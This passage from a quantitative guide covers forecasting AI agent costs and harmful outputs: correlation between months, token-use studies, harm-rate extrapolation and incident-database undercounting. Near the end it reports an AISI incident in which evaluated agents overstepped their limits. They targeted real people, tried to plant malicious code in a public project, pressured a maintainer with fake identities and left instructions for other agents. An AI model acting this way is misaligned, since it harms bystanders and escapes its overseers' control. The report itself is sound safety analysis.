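where the minimum is over non-negative values of $r$. (Strictly, the smallest value may only be approached.) Our normal months have a 0.04% chance of being negative, which is too small to matter. The best value of $r$ for the budget is about 87.5. The integral is then 19.24 and the denominator is 350, so the limit is 12 × 19.24 / 350, or about 66%.

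We can get the same figure from averages. Suppose the firm overruns its budget in a share $p$ of possible years. In those years the total averages at least 1,400, so the months average at least 116.7. But no month can average more over those years than it does over the share $p$ of years in which it is highest. If each month's amount is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, its highest 66% of values average 116.7. A larger share would average less, so $p$ can't be more than 66%. The true maximum may be slightly lower, because Embrechts and Puccetti's limit isn't always attainable for more than two amounts.

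At the other extreme, the chance can be zero. If the months are jointly normal and every pair has a correlation of −1/11, the bracket in the variance formula is 0 and the total is always 1,200. Puccetti and Wang call amounts with a constant total a *joint mix*. They also give an example in which three amounts, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, always add up to 15. A finance team that cut usage after every expensive month would make the firm's total spending vary less, though it would hardly make it constant.

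So twelve perfectly accurate monthly forecasts are compatible with any chance of an overrun from 0% to roughly 66%. Rüschendorf (2016), in *Risk bounds and partial dependence information*, warns that limits based only on marginal distributions may be too wide to use, and surveys ways to narrow them with partial information about dependence. Suppose we know that the months are uncorrelated, a weaker condition than independence. The variance of the total is then 10,800. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of being at least $t$ above the average is at most $v/(v+t^2)$, where $v$ is the variance. With $t = 200$, this is 10,800 / 50,800, or 21%. The upper limit has fallen by two-thirds, but it is still almost eight times the 2.7% for independent normal months.

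Embrechts and Puccetti give an example with three losses whose distributions have long upper tails. If only each loss's own distribution is known, the level that the total has a 1% chance of exceeding could be as high as 46.7. Once they specified how the first loss was related to each of the others, this upper limit fell to 30.0. With ten losses, the limit fell by a smaller proportion, from 306 to 263.

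All these limits depend on the monthly forecasts being correct. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends Makarov's limits for two amounts to cases where the marginal distributions may be wrong.

### Why moving together is not always the worst case

The chance of an overrun can be higher than the 28.9% that perfect positive correlation gives. It is 46% in the busy-year example, so perfect positive correlation is not the worst case.

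When the two uniform amounts are always equal, their highest values occur together, so the sums that reach 1.5 average 1.75 and can be as high as 2. In the 50% arrangement, a very high value of one amount occurs with a moderate value of the other, such as 0.95 with 0.55, and the sum only just reaches 1.5. This spreads the high values over more sums, so the total reaches the threshold twice as often.

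The expected overrun is largest when the amounts in each period rise and fall together. Puccetti and Wang explain that moving together maximises the average of every convex function of the total, meaning one whose slope never falls as the total rises. The variance is the average of such a function, and so is the expected overrun, which counts zero for a year within budget and the excess for any other year. The probability of crossing the threshold is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and then stays flat. That function is not convex, so moving together does not necessarily maximise the probability.

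| Dependence between the months | Chance of reaching 1,400 | Expected overrun, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | about 1,000 |
| Correlation of 0.8 between neighbours | 21.4% | about 31,000 |
| Busy or quiet year | 46% | about 45,000 |
| Perfect correlation | 28.9% | about 65,000 |

A finance director who must cover any overrun can therefore treat perfect correlation between periods as the worst case for the expected overrun. But if any overrun would break a contract or trigger a shutdown, assuming perfect correlation may understate the probability of that happening.

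### When independence is a reasonable approximation

Assuming independence works best when the correlations are close to zero at every lag and the threshold is near the average. With a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring months, the chance of reaching 1,250 is 33.0%, compared with 31.5% under independence, which is a negligible difference for most purposes. But for a threshold of 1,500, the same correlation more than doubles the chance, from 0.19% to 0.42%. Small correlations at many lags can also add up. If every pair of months has a correlation of 0.1, the bracket in the variance formula is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, and the chance of reaching 1,400 is 9.2% instead of 2.7%.

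Independence can be a useful cautious assumption when estimating the chance of at least one rare event, even if it is false. With a 2% chance each month, the yearly chance can't exceed 12 × 2% = 24% under any form of dependence, and independence already gives 21.5%. The assumption may therefore greatly overstate the risk, but can't understate it by much. This isn't true for higher thresholds such as three events, where independence gave 0.15% and full dependence gave 2%.

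Assuming that months are independent can also give a good estimate for very large totals when a single extreme month could exceed the threshold, as with a bill that is usually modest but becomes huge if an agent gets stuck in a loop. *Tail approximations for sums of dependent regularly varying random variables* (Cossette, Marceau and colleagues, 2018) discusses amounts whose chance of exceeding a high level falls roughly as a power of that level. For the family of dependence models it covers, if an extreme value in one month doesn't make extremes in the others likely, the chance that the total exceeds a very high level is close to the sum of each month's chance of exceeding that level by itself. Independent months would give the same result, so dependence between ordinary months hardly affects the estimate.

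The chance that a year's total exceeds a threshold depends heavily on whether extreme months coincide. Suppose the chance that a month's amount exceeds a given level is inversely proportional to the square of that level, and each month has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the year's threshold by itself. If the extremes don't coincide, the chance for the year is about 12 in a million. If all twelve months are always equal, each needs to reach only a twelfth of the threshold. That is 144 times as likely, so the chance for the year is 144 in a million.

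Finally, months that are dependent overall may be independent once we know the shared cause. In the busy-year example, a forecaster can sample the months independently within each kind of year and then average the results, which gives the correct 46% (0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 0%). If the forecaster instead drew a new kind of year for every month, the busy and quiet months would mostly cancel out, and the estimated chance of an overrun would wrongly fall back to 2.7%.

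## Forecasting the amount in each period

The budget example assumed that each month's AI spending had a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000. A practical way to make such a forecast is to split the amount into factors that someone can measure separately. Spending can be split into users, tasks, tokens and prices, and harmful outputs into the amount of use and the rate of harm.

### Four factors in a monthly bill

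A shorter version of Medisetty's breakdown of the Uber bill has four factors:

$$\text{spending} = \text{users} \times \text{tasks per user} \times \text{tokens per task} \times \text{price per token}$$

Suppose a firm expects 500 users, 40 tasks per user each month, 2 million tokens per task and an average price of $2.50 per million tokens. The monthly forecast is then 20,000 tasks, 40 billion tokens and a bill of $100,000.

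Each factor is uncertain, and because they multiply, it is easier to describe the uncertainty as a ratio. A *geometric standard deviation* of 1.2 means that about two-thirds of outcomes lie between the median divided by 1.2 and the median times 1.2. This is exact for a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a normal distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up:

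| Factor | Median | Geometric standard deviation | Its logarithm | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| Tasks per user | 40 | 1.20 | 0.182 | 0.033 |
| Tokens per task | 2 million | 1.15 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| Price per million tokens | $2.50 | 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.009 |

The squares add up to 0.071, and the square root of that sum is 0.266. The geometric standard deviation of the bill is therefore $e^{0.266}$, or about 1.3. The bill has a 90% chance of falling between about $65,000 and $155,000. Its mean is $104,000 and its standard deviation is $28,000, close to the figures in the budget example.

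A common mistake is to multiply the high-end estimates. If we multiply the values that each of the four factors has a 5% chance of exceeding, we get $232,000. The chance of a bill that high is less than 1 in 1,000, because all four factors would have to be unusually high together, or one of them extremely high.

The log-normal shape matters most for extreme months. A bill above $200,000 has a 0.5% chance under this forecast, but only a 0.04% chance under a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000.

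The factors may not be independent. A campaign to promote coding agents could raise both the number of users and the number of tasks each user runs. If the logarithms of those two factors have a correlation of 0.5, the geometric standard deviation of the bill rises from 1.31 to 1.35. A price rise could have the opposite effect by pushing the firm towards cheaper models.

### How much one task costs

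The number of tokens per task is the hardest of the four factors to guess. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured it for eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub. Each model tried each task four times as an agent that could read and edit files and run tests.

The kind of task affected token use the most. An agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, mainly because the agent rereads its whole history at every step. A firm therefore needs separate forecasts for agents and for chat. If agentic tasks rise from 1% to 2% of a firm's tasks and the rest are chats, its token use nearly doubles, from 13 to 25 times what it would be if every task were a chat.

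The coding tasks that used the most tokens used about 7 million more on average than those that used the fewest. Human judgements of difficulty predicted token use only roughly. Of the tasks that experts thought would take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

Token use also depended on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. If our firm switched models and each of its 20,000 monthly tasks used 1.5 million more tokens, its monthly cost would rise by $75,000 at the same price per token. Such a switch is a shared cause because it changes the cost of every task at once. These figures soon go out of date (Kimi-K2 already has a successor, Kimi K3), so a firm should measure token use on its own current model.

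### Typical and extreme differences between runs

Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task could differ by a factor of up to 30 in total tokens. But across a model's four runs on each task, the most expensive run was on average only about twice as expensive as the least expensive.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34 in cost among identical reruns, which looks smaller than the previous figure. He ran Kimi K3 on five tasks from the same benchmark, with twelve versions of each task description and three levels of "thinking effort", a setting for how much the model reasons. He ran each combination fifteen times, for 2,700 runs in total.

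The figures of 1.34 and 2 are consistent. The first is a standard deviation expressed as a ratio, which describes the typical distance from the middle, while the second comes from Bai and colleagues' comparison of the most and least expensive of four runs. The highest and lowest of four draws from a normal distribution are on average 2.06 standard deviations apart. If costs are log-normal, the logarithms of the highest and lowest cost therefore differ on average by 2.06 × ln 1.34 = 0.60, which corresponds to a ratio of $e^{0.60}$, or about 1.8.

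Typical variation between runs does not explain a ratio of 30. Eight models and 500 tasks give 4,000 sets of four runs. If the geometric standard deviation were 1.34 in every set, the largest ratio would be only about 5.5, so some combinations of model and task must vary much more than is typical. A likely reason is that agents sometimes get stuck, since Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files in the more expensive runs. The two runs furthest apart may also have used different models, although Smékal takes the ratio of 30 to refer to identical reruns.

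How much this matters depends on the number of tasks. A geometric standard deviation of 1.34 means an ordinary standard deviation of about 30% of the mean. Over 20,000 independent tasks, the standard deviation of the total is 30% / √20,000, or 0.2% of the bill. If one run in 1,000 also gets stuck and costs 30 times the usual amount, the firm would expect 20 such runs a month, which would add about 3% to the bill. Chance variation in their number would move the bill by less than 1%.

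By contrast, a small team with 100 tasks a month has a 9.5% chance of at least one stuck run each month, and a single one adds 29% to that month's bill. Its forecast should include a separate small chance of a very expensive month, which a log-normal distribution fitted to ordinary months would miss.

For the larger firm, almost all the uncertainty comes from conditions that affect many tasks at once. Smékal measured two of them. Raising the thinking effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased the average cost of a run from about 12 to 56 cents. Replacing a full task description with a short user story raised the cost by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task. A change in the default effort setting could therefore affect the total far more than the random variation between runs.

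### Estimating the cost before the work starts

A firm could ask the agent how many tokens a task will need. Bai and colleagues tested this by letting each model inspect the code and estimate its own token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, so even the best set of estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variance in token use (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

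The estimates were also too low for every model. This is the more serious problem for a monthly forecast, because random errors largely cancel over thousands of tasks, but if the estimates are 30% too low on average, the forecast for the month will be too. The firm would have to compare past estimates with actual use and scale up the new ones accordingly. Asking a model for an estimate also adds a cost, which ranged from under 6% of the cost of the task for GPT-5.2 to more than twice the cost of the task for two older Claude models.

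A trial run of the new task gives a better forecast. Smékal used four tasks to learn how much more some settings cost than others, then predicted the cost of a fifth task in its untried settings. Without a trial of the fifth task, the median error was 161%. One trial run, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, and ten reduced it to 25%. To cover the actual cost in 90% of settings, he had to multiply the prediction from a single trial by 1.9. These percentages are a rough guide because they come from only five tasks and one model.

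A firm can estimate its monthly total by running a random sample of its planned tasks. If the standard deviation between tasks is as large as the mean cost, a sample of 100 tasks gives the average to within about 10%, and 400 tasks to within about 5%. The firm shouldn't multiply its whole monthly forecast by 1.9, since the errors for separate tasks partly cancel.

Vendors also charge different rates for different types of token. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost the most. Fresh input costs less, and cached input, which the vendor has already processed once, costs the least. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, while fresh input made up 13% of the cost. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An average price per token from one model can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the vendors' price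 lists look alike.

### Harmful outputs as exposure times rate

The same approach works for harm. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as queries served or miles driven. If $Q$ is the number of queries in a period and $p$ is the average chance that a query leads to a harmful output, then

$$\text{expected harmful outputs} = Q \times p$$

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) applied this split to conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated exposure from user numbers and OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated the rate from OpenAI's tests of how often its models gave undesired responses. Their estimate was about 60% until July 2025, 20%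 in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Rate | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds even though the rate fell by almost half. Extending the total's growth by another year gives a forecast of about 6.7 million for 2026. Multiplying exposure by the rate gives a much lower number. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots had 243 million weekly US users by December 2025, and 0.15% of these is about 365,000 conversations a week, or 19 million a year. At a rate of 8%, that gives 1.5 million harmful responses. Even if exposure doubled, the total would be 3 million, less than in 2025.

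These figures depend on strong assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues applied one company's figures to all chatbots. OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations, so the rates are probably too high for ordinary conversations. Mengesha and colleagues suggested that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. A forecast for 2026 should be at least that uncertain.

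### Measuring the rate with repeated prompts

The rate for a particular model can come from tests. Most safety benchmarks run each prompt only a few times, although a model's responses to the same prompt vary. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models the same 90 or so risky prompts, up to 100 times each. With more repetitions, every model failed on some prompts that had looked safe after three tries.

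The rate depended heavily on what counted as a failure. Broadwater compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and scaled their failure rates to 100,000 queries:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Also other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma's rate is about four times that of GPT-OSS under the narrowest definition and eleven times under the middle one. These are rates per 100,000 *risky* prompts. If only one in 1,000 queries from ordinary users is risky, and the rest cause no harm, Gemma would give about 5 harmful responses per 100,000 queries instead of 5,361. Estimating the share of queries that are risky is therefore as important as the test.

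The formula $Q \times p$ gives the expected number even if responses aren't independent, because dependence changes the spread of a total but not its average. Broadwater says the formula assumes independence, but it only requires the rate $p$ to be correct for the period.

The chance of exceeding a threshold depends on more than the average. Suppose a chatbot serves 100,000 queries a month and gives 10 harmful responses on average. If the harmful responses are independent, the monthly number follows a Poisson distribution. Suppose instead that a new *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, spreads among users in one month out of ten. The expected number is 55 in such a month and 5 in any other, so the average is still 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.

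| | Independent responses | Jailbreak in one month out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 10 | 235 |
| Chance of at least 12 | 30% | 10.5% |
| Chance of at least 20 | 0.3% | 10% |

The jailbreak makes 20 harmful responses about 30 times as likely, but it makes 12 less likely, because most months now have fewer harmful responses. This is *overdispersion*, meaning that counts vary more than they would if events were independent and occurred at a constant rate. Here the dependence is between responses in the same month, so it changes that month's marginal distribution regardless of how the months are related. Faulty model updates can also cause overdispersion, as can errors that follow earlier errors in a conversation.

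Broadwater recognises that such dependence would make estimates of uncertainty too optimistic. A forecaster needs records from several months of use to estimate how much the rate will vary between months, because a test that repeats the same prompts under fixed conditions can't measure that variation.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Tests are often too small to find the worst behaviour. If a model produces no harmful outputs in 1,000 test queries, its harmful output rate could still be 0.3%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of producing none. At that rate, it would produce about 3,000 harmful outputs over a million queries.

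*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour being tested. This is more informative than recording only whether the model misbehaved, because a query that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. One way to estimate the probability is to sample many responses and count how many show the behaviour. Another, which takes less computation, is to pick one specific harmful response and calculate the probability that the model would write it.

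The queries with the highest probabilities usually carry most of the risk, and a larger deployment is likely to include worse ones than the test did. Jones and colleagues therefore look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let $q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln q(n) = C\,n^{-d}$$

where $C$ and $d$ are constants. In terms of the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$, this is a straight line against $\ln n$, and they fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The theory allows three general patterns, and Jones and colleagues chose the one called Gumbel.

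An example with invented numbers shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Ten times as many queries has halved the exponent from 8 to 4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase halves it again:

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 0.000001% |
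| 1,000 (from the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10% |

Even the worst query in a test of 1,000 would almost always look safe, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that produced the behaviour about 10% of the time.

From the elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of all the queries in a deployment, we can calculate the chance of at least one harmful output. The model avoids the behaviour on query $i$ with probability $1 - p_i$. If it responds to each query once, and the responses are independent given the queries, we multiply these chances and subtract from 1:

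$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

If 10,000 independent queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the probability of at least one harmful output is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. For higher thresholds, we can approximate the number of harmful outputs with a Poisson distribution whose mean is the sum of the queries' probabilities, as long as each probability is small. Here the sum is 1, so the chance of at least five harmful outputs is about 0.4%.

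### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They generated 100,000 queries for each topic and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to the elicitation probabilities of all the test queries instead of concentrating on the highest.

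| | Extrapolating from the ten highest | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extrapolation was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when it forecast 90,000 queries from 900. But an error of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, seems hard to reconcile with so many close forecasts. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were extremely small, so even errors of this size could be tiny in absolute terms.

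For the chance of at least one harmful output, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20. A forecast of 0.1% might mean that the true chance is 2% or 0.005%. This is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to choose between limits of 1,000 and 2,000 harmful outputs. The method did better in a smaller test, in which Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. The average error for the highest probability in that test was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Sampling this way takes a lot of compute, which they suggest reducing with importance sampling.

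The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, and that this distribution doesn't change over time. In a real deployment, users break both assumptions when they learn which prompts work and share them. The experiments also covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many. Jones and colleagues propose repeating the forecast during deployment with recent queries, which would catch gradual changes. The forecast would still need a separate scenario for sudden changes, such as a jailbreak that spreads within days.

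Uncertainty about the rate can be far larger than random variation in the count. Suppose a forecaster expects 2 million queries next month, with a geometric standard deviation of 1.3, and 5 harmful outputs per million queries, with a geometric standard deviation of 2. The median forecast is 10 harmful outputs. Combining the two factors as for the bill gives a geometric standard deviation of 2.1, so the expected number has a 90% chance of being between 3 and 34, and a 17% chance of being 20 or more. A forecaster who treated both the rate and the number of queries as certain would put the chance of 20 or more harmful outputs at 0.3%.

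### What incident databases count

Outsiders who can't test a model or see its logs often rely on public incident databases, which mostly collect news reports. The number of incidents in such a database has three factors:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{rate} \times \text{share that gets reported}$$

Suppose a system has 10 million uses a month and causes 2 incidents per million uses, and half of the incidents reach the database. The database then records 10 of the 20 incidents. If it records 15 the next month, use may have grown by half, the system may have become more dangerous, or journalists may have reported 75% of the incidents instead of 50%. There were 30 incidents in the first two cases but still 20 in the third.

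Only a tiny share of some harms gets reported. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave 2.4 million harmful responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2024, and 4 million in 2025. They found only two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in the public AI Incident Database. They treat database counts only as a lower limit on the true number.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods that health agencies use to track diseases from incomplete reports. It tests these methods on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report the miles their cars drive and to report every collision within ten days. These reports provide a fairly complete record to compare with the AI Incident Database.

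The two records hardly agreed. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reports raised it to no more than 0.199. News coverage can also move in the opposite direction from the harm. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to nearly zero, while incidents in the database rose. The increase was not statistically significant, but a forecaster who relied on the database would not have seen the improvement.

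Correcting for exposure is easier when someone measures it. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 per million miles. In a month with 1.05 million miles, the most in that period, we would expect about 1.75 recorded incidents. This is probably too high for California, because some of the incidents happened elsewhere. Nobody counts deepfake use, so Abraham and colleagues substituted the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, which can show roughly when the tools spread but not how many deepfakes people made with them. They also used Google search data to adjust for public attention. More searches were associated with more recorded incidents, but the association could have been due to chance.

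Late reports also make the counts for the most recent periods too low. For self-driving cars, the mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. The distribution that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of only 17 days, so most reports arrive quickly and a few arrive years later. By that distribution, 59% of reports arrive within 30 days, 82% within 180 days and 88% within a year.

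These shares can be used to correct recent counts for late reports, which epidemiologists call *nowcasting*. If a database has 6 incidents that happened 30 days ago, and 59% of such incidents have been reported by now, the best estimate of the true number is 6 / 0.59, or about 10. It could easily be 8 or 13, so the forecast should include that uncertainty. There were 565 reports on only 75 incidents, and if the delays include later reports on incidents already in the database, they are longer than the time it takes an incident to first enter the database. The correction for one kind of incident also doesn't apply to others, because delays differ, and the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

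A forecaster should also count incidents by the date they happened. When Abraham and colleagues did this for self-driving cars, the variance of the monthly counts was only 1.2 times their mean, close to the ratio of 1.0 for a Poisson distribution. Elsewhere they give a ratio of 12 to 14, apparently from counting by report date, and reports cluster when one accident attracts many articles. A forecast fitted to those counts would greatly overstate the monthly variation in incidents.

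## Measuring how periods depend on one another

Random differences in cost between tasks largely cancel in a monthly bill, but a change that affects every task doesn't. If the bill covers 10,000 independent tasks, and the standard deviation of a task's cost equals the average cost, the standard deviation of the bill is only 1% of the average bill (1/√10,000). If every task uses 20% more tokens, the bill rises by 20%.

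The same is true of harmful answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that vary between samples from errors that all samples share. Reasoning slips usually vary, so a majority vote over several answers can remove them, but voting doesn't help with a missing fact because every sample shares that error.

Suppose 10,000 users ask a chatbot the same medical question. If each answer independently has a 30% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least 5,000 harmful answers is practically zero. If there is instead a 30% chance that the model has learned a wrong fact and repeats it to everyone, the chance of at least 5,000 harmful answers is 30%. Arbuzov and colleagues present no new data and give no criterion for predicting which kind of error to expect. Asking the model a particular question many times gives a first indication for that question.

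### Four sources of dependence

Increments can depend on one another for several reasons:

- They have a shared cause, such as a price rise or a new model version.
- Conditions persist. A software project that needs heavy use of agents for four months keeps all four bills high.
- One event triggers another, as when an agent saves a false statement in a shared file and other agents act on it.
- The forecaster doesn't know the rate. If a new chatbot gives either 10 or 30 harmful responses a month, a first month with 28 makes a high second month more likely.

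These sources produce different patterns in the data. A shared cause can often be dated, or affects one group and not another. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 184 failed agent runs and found that a model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them, all among the 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One. If the crashes had been spread evenly across the 184 runs, Magentic-One would have had about 8.

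Persistence appears as a correlation between months that weakens as they get further apart, while triggering may leave direct links between events, such as a reused account. An unknown but constant rate leaves no pattern in a single record, because the counts vary independently around the true rate, so the forecast has to include uncertainty about the rate separately.

### Errors that follow errors

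Errors can cluster without causing one another. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of an error at each step, and half are hard, with a 19% chance. Within a task, errors at different steps are independent. After an error, the task has a 95% chance of being hard, so the chance of an error at the next step is 0.95 × 19% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 18%. After a correct step, the same calculation gives about 9%. An observer who didn't know which tasks were hard might conclude that each error doubles the risk of another.

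An experiment can rule this out by inserting the errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous sum by the right amount, even if that sum was already wrong, so that one early mistake would not make every later answer count as an error.

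All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate of 4.5% per turn would be enough to produce that result (0.955¹⁵ ≈ 0.5), but the actual rate rose as the conversation went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was long or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the researchers chose the errors, differences in difficulty can't explain this drop.

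The effect depended on the kind of model. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. For models that don't reason first, showing only the most recent turns also reduced the effect. If a firm changes its model or how its agents store their history, its old records may therefore overstate or understate the dependence.

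The adding task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled the same effect. They warn that judging whether a step is correct is subjective in these tasks.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) compared runs of the same model on the same task. He classed a tool call, such as a search or a file edit, as off-path if it departed from the calls that successful runs had in common. After an off-path call, the chance that the next call would also be off-path rose by 22.7 percentage points, to more than double the baseline. The comparison holds task difficulty fixed, but an event during a run, such as a web page failing to load, could still have caused several off-path calls. An off-path call is also not necessarily a mistake, much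 less a harmful one.

Wang and colleagues review these two studies with several others. They consider both designs strong enough to support causal claims but are more cautious about the other studies. In one of those, an agent's attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference, as in the example above.

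Their own data show that an early error can persist. Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated 95 failed runs for them. The first error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and in 74 runs the agents kept reusing the faulty information. The logs of 68 runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover, and no human has yet checked even a subset of the annotations.

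All these studies concern steps within a run, which may last minutes or hours. Clusters of errors within runs mostly average out over a month. If 8% of 10,000 independent runs contain two errors each, the expected total is 1,600 errors, with a standard deviation of 54, or 3.4%. If the errors were all independent, the standard deviation would be 40, or 2.5%. Both are small compared with a shared shift of 20%. One month's errors can affect the next month's only if something carries over, such as a shared memory or the model itself.

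### A dispersion check on 19 unsanctioned actions

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

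A *dispersion check* compares how widely events are spread with how widely they would be spread if they were independent. Here the average is 19/122 = 0.156 actions per run. If the actions were independent and every run had the same rate, the Poisson chance of no action in a run would be $e^{-0.156}$, or 85.6%. We would expect 14.4% of the 122 runs, or 17.6, to contain at least one action. The chance that 19 independent actions would fall in 10 runs or fewer is below one in a million.

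Differences between models explain part of the clustering. The table repeats the calculation with a separate rate for each model:

| Model | Runs | Actions | Expected runs with an action | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 14.0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 19 | 16.0 | 10 |

Allowing for the different rates lowers the expected number from 17.6 to 16.0, which closes about a fifth of the gap. Within the Mythos 5 runs alone, the probability that 17 independent actions would fall in 9 or fewer runs is about 1 in 3,000.

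Details in the report suggest three causes of the remaining clustering. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. That agent also influenced later runs by leaving accounts and instructions on GitHub that other agents found and used. Finally, several runs shared a misconfigured prompt, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

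A margin of error that treats the 122 runs as independent would therefore be too narrow. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

### Autocorrelation in a record

To measure dependence between months, we first subtract each month's forecast from the actual amount. If there are no past forecasts, we can subtract the average of the recorded amounts instead. Suppose spending over eight months was 80, 90, 110, 120, 110, 100, 90 and 100. The average is 100, and the deviations from it are −20, −10, 10, 20, 10, 0, −10 and 0.

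The estimated autocorrelation at lag 1 is the average product of neighbouring deviations, divided by the average squared deviation. The seven products add up to 500 and average 71.4. The eight squares add up to 1,200 and average 150. The estimate is 71.4/150, or 0.48.

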